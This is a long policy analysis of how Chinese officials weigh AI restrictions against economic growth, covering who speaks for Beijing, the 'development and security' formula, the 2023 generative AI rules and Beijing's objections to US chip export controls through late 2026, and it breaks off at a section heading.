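# How the Chinese Government Weighs AI Restrictions Against Economic Development, and How Its Stance on AI Oversight Has Changed

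## Who speaks for Beijing on AI, and four kinds of restriction

The Chinese government expects artificial intelligence (AI) to drive much of the country's economic growth over the next decade, and its officials have long objected to limits that would slow the technology. Since about 2023 they have also spoken more often and more specifically about the danger of people losing control of AI systems. In early December 2026 Beijing was still refusing calls to slow work on the most advanced models, while it drafted an AI law and held talks with the United States on AI risk.

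This history raises the questions of why Chinese officials see restrictions on AI as harmful to development and how much their stance on overseeing AI has really changed. On the first, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, says in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* that growth matters so much to the Communist Party's legitimacy that the Party does not want AI rules heavy enough to stall it and scare away investment. The second question is harder to answer because much of the evidence consists of statements by people with very different amounts of power.

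### The bodies that make and state AI policy

China has two interlocking hierarchies, the Communist Party and the state. The policy analyst Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it either through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies. At the top are General Secretary Xi Jinping, who is also the state president, and the Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders with a smaller Standing Committee above it. The Politburo holds regular study sessions, where experts lecture on a theme and Xi sets out the Party's line on it.

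Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that China should ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable". Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, treat his speeches as an authoritative source of general direction, but they find no sign that Xi or the Party leadership gets involved in the details of AI rules. Lower-level officials repeat his wording. A foreign ministry spokesperson used the same three adjectives almost eight years later, in September 2026, so the phrase alone is poor evidence of a change in stance. New wording from Xi is better evidence, such as his statement at a January 2026 study session for Party leaders that China must not let AI "spiral out of control".

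The State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans, including the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and AI Plus, the 2025 programme to spread AI through industry, services and public administration. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call such plans "wish lists" because they announce goals and political will but leave the ministries to work out the means.

Nearly all the rules come from the ministries and two agencies of similar rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led on binding rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content. It is also the office of a Party commission that Xi once chaired and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. For most of the past five years, Sheehan writes, the CAC was mainly concerned with the political content AI systems might produce. In the last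 two years or so, it has also taken an interest in psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The CAC oversees TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which writes the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had a small part in AI policy until ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and China's leaders saw how far behind the United States they were. They then apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. Nobody has announced this role, and Sheehan, who warns that parts of his account are informed speculation, cannot say how, or how well, the coordination works. Signs of the role appear in key AI regulations, which have listed the NDRC as the second signatory since mid-2023, and in the work on AI Plus, which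 it leads. Sheehan's contacts also told him that the NDRC is in charge of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

Several ministries have narrower parts:

- The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and answers American trade measures.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy, which its Department of Arms Control coordinates, and its spokespeople take questions from foreign reporters on most working days.
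- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps to test AI for cyber vulnerabilities.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after industrial uses and co-signs the CAC's regulations.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going, and has had less to do with domestic rules since a reorganisation in 2023.

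Among these bodies, Qiao-Franco and van Beek place the science and industry ministries on the lenient side of AI regulation and the CAC on the strict side. Public backlash against a use of AI tends to strengthen the strict side, while foreign competition tends to strengthen the lenient side. Writing in April 2025, they expected the weak economy and the race with the United States to give the two ministries more influence. Sheehan's map, drawn about a year later, only partly supports this prediction. A development agency had gained influence, but it was the NDRC rather than either ministry, and the CAC had moved further into AI safety.

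Joint documents hide some of these differences. Eight bodies, including the CAC, the NDRC and the commerce ministry, signed MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT promised both faster development and stronger security in their joint opinions on AI agents, an approach that Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes as the familiar playbook.

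### How much weight a statement carries

The table ranks the kinds of statement most common in arguments about China's AI policy, from most to least authoritative.

| Kind of statement | Who makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech by Xi | The top leader | Keynote at the World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 |
| Party decision | The Central Committee, the Politburo or a Party commission | Revival of the Central Science and Technology Commission, 2023 |
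| Binding regulation | The CAC, usually with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 |
| Non-binding framework | TC260 and similar bodies | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 |
| Spokesperson's answer | A ministry | Foreign ministry on calls to slow AI, 15 September 2026 |
| State-media editorial | A newspaper under Party control | *Global Times* on the same calls, 13 September 2026 |
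| Adviser's remark | A scholar or industry figure | A Tsinghua University professor quoted in the *Global Times* |

This ranking is rough. A formal decision by the Central Committee might belong above a speech, although the two seldom conflict. State Council plans would rank near binding regulations, though they carry no penalties. A ministry's written statement counts for about as much as its spokesperson's answer, and on diplomacy either may be a better guide than a standards committee's framework. The *People's Daily*, the Party's official newspaper, reserves certain pen names for authoritative commentaries, as CSIS notes. A piece under one of those names should rank much higher than an ordinary editorial.

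Political authority also differs from legal force. Xi's speeches carry the most political authority and are the place to start for understanding where policy is heading, but no regulator can fine a company for breaching one. The 2023 measures on generative AI carry less political authority, but companies can be penalized for violating them. Regulations like these set out what a Chinese AI company must do in the near term.

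Many of the statements in this debate come from the World AI Conference (WAIC), held annually in Shanghai since 2018, which combines a trade fair with policy speeches to a foreign audience. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July alongside a high-level meeting on global AI governance. Xi gave the keynote in person. More than 1,100 exhibitors took part, and officials, executives and researchers came from over 100 countries and international organisations, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026). Several institutions were involved even in the run-up, and it was a deputy head of the NDRC who announced the dates in June, as reported in Xinhua's *China to host 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai in July* (2026).

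### A misattribution in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. He also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Two days later Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the Chinese commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI".

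The headline is wrong, and the commerce ministry was not replying to the essay. The Cold War phrase came from an editorial in the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) correctly reported. The ministry made its remark on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to an American accusation that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) gives the date and the subject, and adds that the ministry was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" on AI with the United States. The report that Stan drew on, Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, also said that the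 remark came first.

The government's own reply came from foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as quoted in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify. The written answer, published in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026), was noticeably milder. Guo said that, with AI developing so fast, it was all the more important "to promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He did not mention the Cold War, and he neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

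The editorial is not a reliable guide to the Chinese government's position. It denounced the slowdown as a plot, which goes well beyond what the ministry said, and it ignored the risk behind the slowdown, which the government has addressed.

Advisers' remarks can mislead in the opposite direction. Liu Shaoshan, an AI researcher in Shenzhen, told the *Global Times* that mature governance means "ensuring that humans retain ultimate control" of AI, whoever develops it. Quoting only that remark as "China's view" would make Beijing look more open to joint safety rules than the ministry's statements that week did.

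The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) describes an earlier case of this mistake, in which a *Global Times* editorial became a headline in The Guardian about China taking Taiwan by force. It blames deadlines, which push reporters to use the sources that are easiest to get. 88 Bar's *Decoding the 'voice of China' through media reports* makes the same complaint and argues that the foreign ministry, despite its limited power, is more authoritative than a mass-market newspaper. The *Global Times* still has some value as evidence. It belongs to the *People's Daily* group, and its hostility to the essay was not far from the ministry's first answer. It can show which arguments the Party is happy to see in print, but these are not necessarily the government's position.

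### Four kinds of restriction

"Restriction" here means any limit on building, selling or using AI. Chinese officials deal with four kinds, and they treat them very differently.

Export controls limit what may be sold abroad. The ones that hurt China most are American limits on advanced chips and the machines that make them. CGTN (2025) reported the foreign ministry's complaint that Washington has "overstretched the concept of security" and uses trade and technology as tools. Beijing objects to foreign controls aimed at China, but it also has its own. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents, lists an October 2026 public consultation on revising China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports.

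Domestic rules are the limits China places on AI within its borders, mostly on its own companies. They can be a burden. When the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI filed to list its shares in Hong Kong, it warned investors about the cost of complying with at least half a dozen AI-related regulations. Regulators can also slow a product down without a new law, as they did with some self-driving systems after a crash in March 2025 killed three students.

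International agreements, which China both proposes and signs, commit several governments to shared rules or institutions. On 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body that China had proposed a year earlier. Signing an agreement does not always mean accepting a limit. The measures Xi announced the next day, set out in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), included 5,000 training places for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of them. These are forms of aid and do not restrict AI development.

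A pace limit deliberately slows or pauses work on frontier AI to keep models from becoming more capable, at least for a time. China requires companies to test many models before release, which can delay a product, but these tests are not pace limits. They grew out of controls on online content and were never meant to hold back capabilities. A pace limit also depends more than the other kinds of restriction on what rivals do. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries declined to slow down too.

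In his essay, Amodei called for both a limit on the pace of AI development and export controls on chips. He wrote that the measures against China could widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected in the *Global Times* that Amodei admits a global slowdown would need China's cooperation but also wants to hold China back. A Chinese official who condemns the essay may therefore be rejecting the slowdown, the chip controls or both.

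The common claim that "China opposes AI restrictions" is therefore too broad to be true or false. In a single answer on the eve of WAIC, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson opposed "technological blockade" and also called on all parties to "hold on to the bottom line of security" and improve global governance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). These positions are compatible because the first concerns foreign export controls and the second concerns rules that Beijing would write or help to write. By December 2026, the government was fighting American chip controls, revising its own export controls, adding domestic rules, promoting a new international organisation and refusing a pace limit.

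## "Development and security": the official formula and the economic case behind it

Chinese officials explain positions as different as these with a single formula, that China must "coordinate development and security" (*tongchou fazhan he anquan*), which means pursuing growth and safety together without giving up either. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Global AI Governance Initiative), from October 2023, uses another version that puts "equal weight" on the two. That wording is slightly stronger, since a government can coordinate two goals while caring much more about one. Neither version settles what an official should do when a measure helps one goal and harms the other.

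Longer versions of the formula avoid the problem by presenting the goals as compatible. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences gives the usual wording in *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a debate on China's planned AI law: high-quality development promotes high-level security, and high-level security protects high-quality development.

### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety", as in a machine that does not hurt its users, and "security", as in a state that can hold off its enemies, so English translators have to pick one. Yang Jianjun, a law professor in Xi'an, uses the word broadly. He starts with the list in a 2023 white paper on AI standards, which includes resistance to hackers, reliability, fairness and privacy. He then adds national security and, more surprisingly, the *anquan* of technological development and innovation.

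An official who promises stronger AI *anquan* may mean censorship, cyber defence or keeping models under human control. Before late 2022 the word mostly referred to control of online content, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The ambiguity has since misled foreign readers. When the Party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in July 2024, some of these readers expected formal government work on the risks of frontier AI, but months passed without a clear sign of an institution to do it.

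Yang's last item matters most for the economic argument. If innovation is itself a part of *anquan*, slow innovation counts as a security failure.

### From Party doctrine to AI policy

The pairing of development and security is older than China's AI policy. In a May 2014 speech about peace in Asia, Xi told a regional summit in Shanghai that development is the foundation of security and security the precondition for development. China Daily's *Asia needs sustainable, durable security* (2014) quotes him as adding that for most Asian countries development "means the greatest security". The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, read the speech as redefining security in a way that let Beijing treat its territorial disputes as secondary to trade.

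Three years later the State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Security appears in the plan largely as a reason to develop AI. A passage that Yang quotes describes AI as a strategic technology that the major developed countries are pursuing to raise their competitiveness and protect their national security. The State Council also told officials in the plan to take the risks seriously and keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", words Xi repeated to the Politburo in 2018.

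In the plan's first years, the government put growth well ahead of control. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this to a belief that China was catching up and that early regulation would hold it back. Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI in 2017, up from 11% a year before and ahead of the American share of 38%. The plan was not published until that July, so it cannot have caused all of the increase.

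On 28 April 2023, the Politburo covered both development and security in a single sentence about AI. It called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), for a good environment for innovation, and for attention to preventing risks. Security grew more prominent over the following year, but Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, judged that Beijing's safety concerns were still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

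### "Not developing is the greatest insecurity"

The saying "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (*bu fazhan shi zui da de bu anquan*) is blunter than the formula and goes further. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar in Beijing who helped draft a proposal for the AI law, used it as the title of a July 2023 article on China's new rules for generative AI. Zhang repeated it in the 2024 symposium, citing a *People's Daily* report of 20 June 2023.

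On 19 June 2023, Premier Li Qiang told German business leaders in Berlin that "failure to develop is the biggest insecurity", according to the State Council's English report. He was not talking about AI. He said nearly the same thing to the German president that day, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier says biggest risk is non-cooperation* (2023). Germany was then trying to "de-risk" its trade with China, as the German broadcaster DW explained. Li replied that companies understand risk better than anyone and should be the ones to manage it.

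Li may not have coined the phrase, which the Carnegie Endowment describes as common in Party circles. Xi's line from 2014 expresses the same idea positively. In the summer of 2023, an argument against foreign trade barriers became, within a month, an argument for lighter rules at home.

The saying matters because it implies that a restriction that slows growth can also weaken security. Suppose the CAC proposes a domestic rule that would make chatbots less harmful but delay new products by six months. By this reasoning, the delay would harm security as well as development, because a poorer country has more discontent at home and less strength against its rivals. An economic planner can then oppose the rule on security grounds, which in the Chinese system is a much stronger position than defending company profits.

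Stagnation may well be dangerous, but a six-month delay is not stagnation, so anyone who uses the saying against a particular rule still has to show that the rule would slow growth enough to matter.

### The economic figures

AI Plus is the main channel for the growth officials expect. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, was already describing it as government policy in March 2024, in a speech recorded in the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). He said the government had always treated the integration of AI with the economy as an important goal. The Carnegie Endowment dates the announcement of AI Plus to an economic policy conference in December 2024, which seems too late.

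In mid-2025 AI Plus was still closer to a slogan than a plan. The State Council's guidelines of August 2025 called for "new-generation intelligent terminals", AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets leave a lot of room for interpretation, since a penetration rate could count people, companies or devices.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, continues in the same direction. The Party's recommendations for it, adopted in October 2025, called for fully implementing AI Plus and listed the coordination of development and security among the plan's principles. They gave no numerical target for AI. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reported that in November 2025 even an official of the internet regulator, CAC chief engineer Wu Dong, said China would keep prioritizing AI development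 throughout the period.

*China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) gives the figures that official media were using in August 2026. More than 30% of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, over 600 million people were using generative AI, and the "core industries of the intelligent economy" were worth more than 1 trillion yuan. Other official statements put the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan. The two figures are compatible because "more than 1 trillion" is only a minimum. They may also refer to different dates or define "core" differently, so the gap between them is not evidence of growth.

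The 2017 plan set a 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry. If officials still measure the industry the same way, China reached that target about four years early.

Even so, the industry's 1.2 trillion yuan is less than 1% of China's annual GDP of about 140 trillion yuan. This comparison probably overstates AI's share, since industry totals of this kind tend to count sales, while GDP counts only value added. The case for AI as a source of national growth therefore depends on what it does for the rest of the economy.

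China's population has been shrinking since 2022, and more than a fifth of its people are over 60, so future growth has to come from higher output per worker. A property slump and heavy local government debt have also made it harder for China to grow by building more, as it used to. Wang Xi, an economist at Peking University, expects AI to move China from growth based on adding labour and capital to growth based on innovation. He points to better product design, quality control and supply chains in an interview, *AI governance can safeguard innovation and inclusive growth, says Peking University scholar* (Liu, 2026).

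### The argument from growth and its weak points

Officials seldom set out the whole argument against heavy restrictions in one place. Put together from their statements and those of sympathetic scholars, it has four premises:

1. China's future growth depends on AI.
2. Restrictions slow AI down.
3. Countries that are catching up pay more for a delay than countries that lead.
4. China can manage the risks while it builds.

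If all four hold, China should keep restrictions light and add them as problems appear. Each is open to a serious objection.

The official figures measure how many people and companies use AI, not how much more they produce. A factory counts as an adopter whether it has doubled its output or only installed an inspection camera. Wang says AI is raising productivity, but he is describing his impressions of a trade conference and offers no measurements. The Carnegie Endowment found in 2025 that many AI applications were struggling to make a profit and that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year. State firms and indebted local governments filled part of the gap, partly because adopting AI helps provincial officials look competent. Such adoption can meet a target without raising output. AI may still raise productivity, since new technologies often take years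 to show up in the statistics. But the claim that it will drive growth is a forecast, and officials tend to present it as fact.

AI could also put people out of work. China's ageing population will eventually leave it short of workers, but its immediate problem has been youth unemployment. The rate reached 21.3% in June 2023, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a time. The AI Plus guidelines tell officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications and to steer resources towards uses that create jobs. Singer, in *How China’s AI diffusion plan could backfire*, warns that China could be the first country to face the labour-market effects of rapid, nationwide adoption. If AI displaces workers faster than the economy can absorb them, growth will come at the expense of stability, and the claim that development *is* security will look much weaker.

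Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, argues in the 2024 symposium that uniform rules for all AI could slow China's effort to catch up. She says small companies suffer most because they know little about the rules, which gives large firms an advantage even when the law treats both equally. Her argument is plausible, and China's binding rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI may have held companies back somewhat. But those rules were already in force when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones, in early 2025.

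Some rules may even help development. Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue point out in the same symposium that people are more likely to use a technology they trust, and companies also find it easier to invest when they know what is forbidden. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, argue that vague rules endanger innovation more than firm ones do. They want the law to set a clear safety floor because they fear that without one, officials will find a security problem in everything and industry will suffer.

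The argument for catching up draws on the experience of developing countries. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, write that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data and models, while many poorer countries lack infrastructure and pay heavily for access. According to an article on the commentary site China-US Focus, China and other developing countries fear missing the technological revolution and becoming the first victims of automation.

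The same article says latecomers have the advantage of learning from the leaders' mistakes. The larger objection is that China no longer fits the description of a latecomer. Zhang Linghan was already calling it a "leading chaser" in 2024. Chen and Gu boast that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), is the world's largest open-source model, and that six of the ten biggest applicants for generative AI patents are headquartered in China. Beijing can fairly say that it is behind the United States in some respects, but it is harder for it to claim the hardships of a poor latecomer while also claiming to be at the frontier.

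**Managing risk.** In July 2026 Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under control, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety organisation. In the Fudan Development Institute's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, Yao Xu, a governance scholar at Fudan, describes how this would work. Developers would consider security from the design stage, regulators would apply stricter or lighter oversight depending on the use, and monitoring would continue once a system was running.

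This is sensible for most harms. A regulator can spot a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and order the company to fix it. Loss of control is different, because an emergency response works only if people notice the emergency and can still act. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview about AI far more capable than humans, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for putting safety first. The interview ran under the phrase "better slow than sorry". The interviewer was a *People's Daily* commentator, so the Party press was at least willing to air the objection.

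The four premises also support some conclusions much better than others. If growth comes mainly from spreading AI through factories and hospitals, a domestic rule that keeps AI out of factories would clearly hurt it. A limit on the pace of frontier AI might do much less harm, at least for a while, because companies could go on spreading the models they already have. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a dialogue in Tokyo said the idea of artificial general intelligence was not driving Party policy, and that Chinese firms needed products that earn money in the wider economy. If the expert is right, the argument from growth strongly supports AI Plus but is a weaker reason for refusing to slow the most advanced models. The obvious reply is that better models would raise productivity more.

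### Neither precaution nor deregulation

In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao argues that lawmakers should move fast in small steps and correct the law as they learn, because the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to become visible. He introduces this approach by contrasting it with the demands of protesters who marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026, calling for a pause in AI development until legal safeguards were in place. Their demand resembled a precautionary rule, under which developers may not proceed until somebody has shown that a technology is safe enough. A supporter of precaution would see the ten-year delay as a reason to wait, since by then the harm may be hard to undo.

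Advocates of plain deregulation see rules mainly as obstacles. In July 2025, President Donald Trump announced a strategy that promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation", SpaceDaily reported. Chinese officials also want to remove obstacles, but under their formula the state's power to intervene is not a problem, so regulators can tighten rules later without contradicting it.

By default, companies in China may build AI systems, and the state may step in whenever it sees a reason to. The exception is political content, where the practice is much closer to precaution and the burden of proof falls on the developer. Companies must register many public chatbots with the CAC, whose staff check how the models answer politically sensitive questions.

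### A test case: the generative AI rules of 2023

The rules for generative AI are a good test of whether the formula ever determines policy, because the government changed its position on them within three months while the formula stayed the same.

In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have required companies to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which no developer of a large language model could have done. Scholars held roundtables and proposed amendments, and the search company Baidu and other firms lobbied quietly. The final version, published in July, was much easier to comply with. Kawashima (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn from control towards innovation. He notes that the CAC issued the draft alone, while seven bodies signed the final measures.

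A loyal official could have defended either text as a way to coordinate development and security, so the formula does not explain the change. The reasons were the shock of ChatGPT, the NDRC's growing role and an economy that had grown by only 3.1% in 2022. Li's remark in Berlin came between the two versions and gave supporters of the softer text a useful slogan, but there is no evidence that it changed the outcome.

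From 2020 to 2022 the Party was equally committed to development and security, but control usually won. Regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked the private tutoring industry. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is healthy, and loosen it when they feel weak. This explanation predicts more than the official formula does, but it fits events only loosely. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3%, and since 2025 China has had both strong AI companies, which would predict tighter control, and a weak economy, which would predict looser control.

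Scholars who accept the formula also disagree about what it requires. In the 2024 symposium, Yang Jianjun argues that AI development should put preventing attacks, misuse and accidents first. Zhao and Zhou write in the same symposium that the primary aim of an AI law is to promote innovation, and complain that their colleagues often forget this. In July 2025, Li Qiang told the World AI Conference that finding the balance between development and security urgently needed wider agreement.

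Under the formula, no official can openly argue for growth regardless of the risks or for an end to AI development. It leaves the choice between those extremes open, though in practice political content is the main exception. The CAC kept its authority over content when it conceded much else in 2023, and its later audits of chatbots concentrated on politically sensitive answers. The phrase "development and security" does not indicate this priority, which comes from the Party's concern for its own rule.

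## Export controls: Beijing's objections to American curbs, and its own

Chinese officials defend their domestic rules as a balance between development and security, but they object to American export controls. They say the controls hold back China's industry and disrupt other countries' trade, and that Washington has exaggerated the threat it cites to justify them. In October 2026, however, Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI models, partly on security grounds.

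### What the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put broad limits on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by designing versions for China with slower links between chips. A year later, BIS replaced the link-speed test with one based on performance density, which is roughly computing power per unit of chip area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). BIS also restricted more chipmaking equipment and extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries.

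In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 organisations to its Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive certain American goods. It also put controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes the target as the production of the most advanced chips.

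The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further, requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide and placing a new control on the weights (trained parameters) of advanced models. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025), but the older chip controls stayed in place.

Some sales to China continued under licence. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

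Until that month, Chinese companies could also rent chips they could not buy. BIS had advised that a data centre selling computing power was not exporting, because it shipped nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the interim rule that BIS released on 16 November a significant policy shift. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies headquartered in China computing power above a set limit. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts that limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one site or across linked sites.

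This unit is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs nearly 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their top speed, which is typical for training, 750 H100s would perform roughly 10^25 operations in a year, about half the number used to train the largest Chinese models so far. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run a product or train a mid-sized model, but probably not enough to compete at the frontier.

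The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is not a total ban, because BIS will decide applications case by case.

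### The objection in Beijing's terms

China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is the use of one country's law to govern conduct in another. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked Washington to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

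Chinese officials object first to how Washington defines national security. In its Chinese text, the commerce ministry accuses Washington of *fanhua*, literally "generalising", the concept, which official translators usually render as "overstretching". Xi made the same complaint about AI in his July 2026 speech. They argue that almost any advanced technology has some military use, so a government that treats every such use as a threat can justify blocking almost anything. This is a fair worry about AI chips, since the same processor can help to design a missile or answer a bank's customers. But Chinese officials have not offered a test for separating real security concerns from overstretched ones, so the charge is hard to prove or refute.

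Guo said the United States was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. His complaint rests on a principle in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative also opposed using technological monopolies to obstruct others.

That right could mean a right to build AI without interference, or a right to buy the necessary parts from whoever makes them. The second is much harder to defend, because no country normally owes another its best technology. The first applies more clearly to the November rule than to a plain refusal to sell. When BIS tells a Malaysian data centre which Chinese customers it may serve, it interferes with a deal between two foreign companies, although the chips contain American technology.

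The last step in Beijing's argument is that the controls hurt everyone. The commerce ministry said the rule would destabilize global semiconductor supply chains. China Daily's *AI curbs show Biden's rejection of cooperation* (2025) had similarly warned that the AI Diffusion Rule would hurt companies in many countries and "divide the world on AI". In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed the November rule on political pressure and power struggles in Washington. WilmerHale's reading gives him some support. The law firm noted that BIS described the rule as written "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and took this as a sign of a split.

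The ministries also said the rule broke understandings between Trump and Xi, who were due to meet in Shenzhen within days. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* adds that the two countries' trade truce was set to expire in January.

### The American reply

Washington defends the controls as a response to a military threat. In October 2023 BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* gave Chinese military modernisation as the reason for them. Three years later, under a different president, BIS said it wanted American technology to spread for legitimate commercial purposes, but not in ways that threaten national security, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. On this view the November rule is only a "logical extension" of the existing controls, because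 a ban on buying chips has little effect if the buyer can rent them elsewhere.

That last point is sound, at least if the original controls were justified. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems used by online shops and social media, which would be odd if the aim were to hurt Chinese technology in general.

Other evidence supports Beijing's case better. The licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on whether it works for the army, so a maker of medical chatbots faces the same limit as a defence contractor. In December 2024 BIS said that its controls had "hindered the PRC's ability to produce advanced semiconductors" and AI. Bessent now argues that American laboratories must keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use. Keeping a rival behind means slowing its development, even if the motive is security.

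Some Americans have doubted that the controls improve security. When the AI Diffusion Rule came out, a vice-president of Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips, wrote that the rule "would do nothing to enhance US security", as quoted in Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025).

### How far the controls bind

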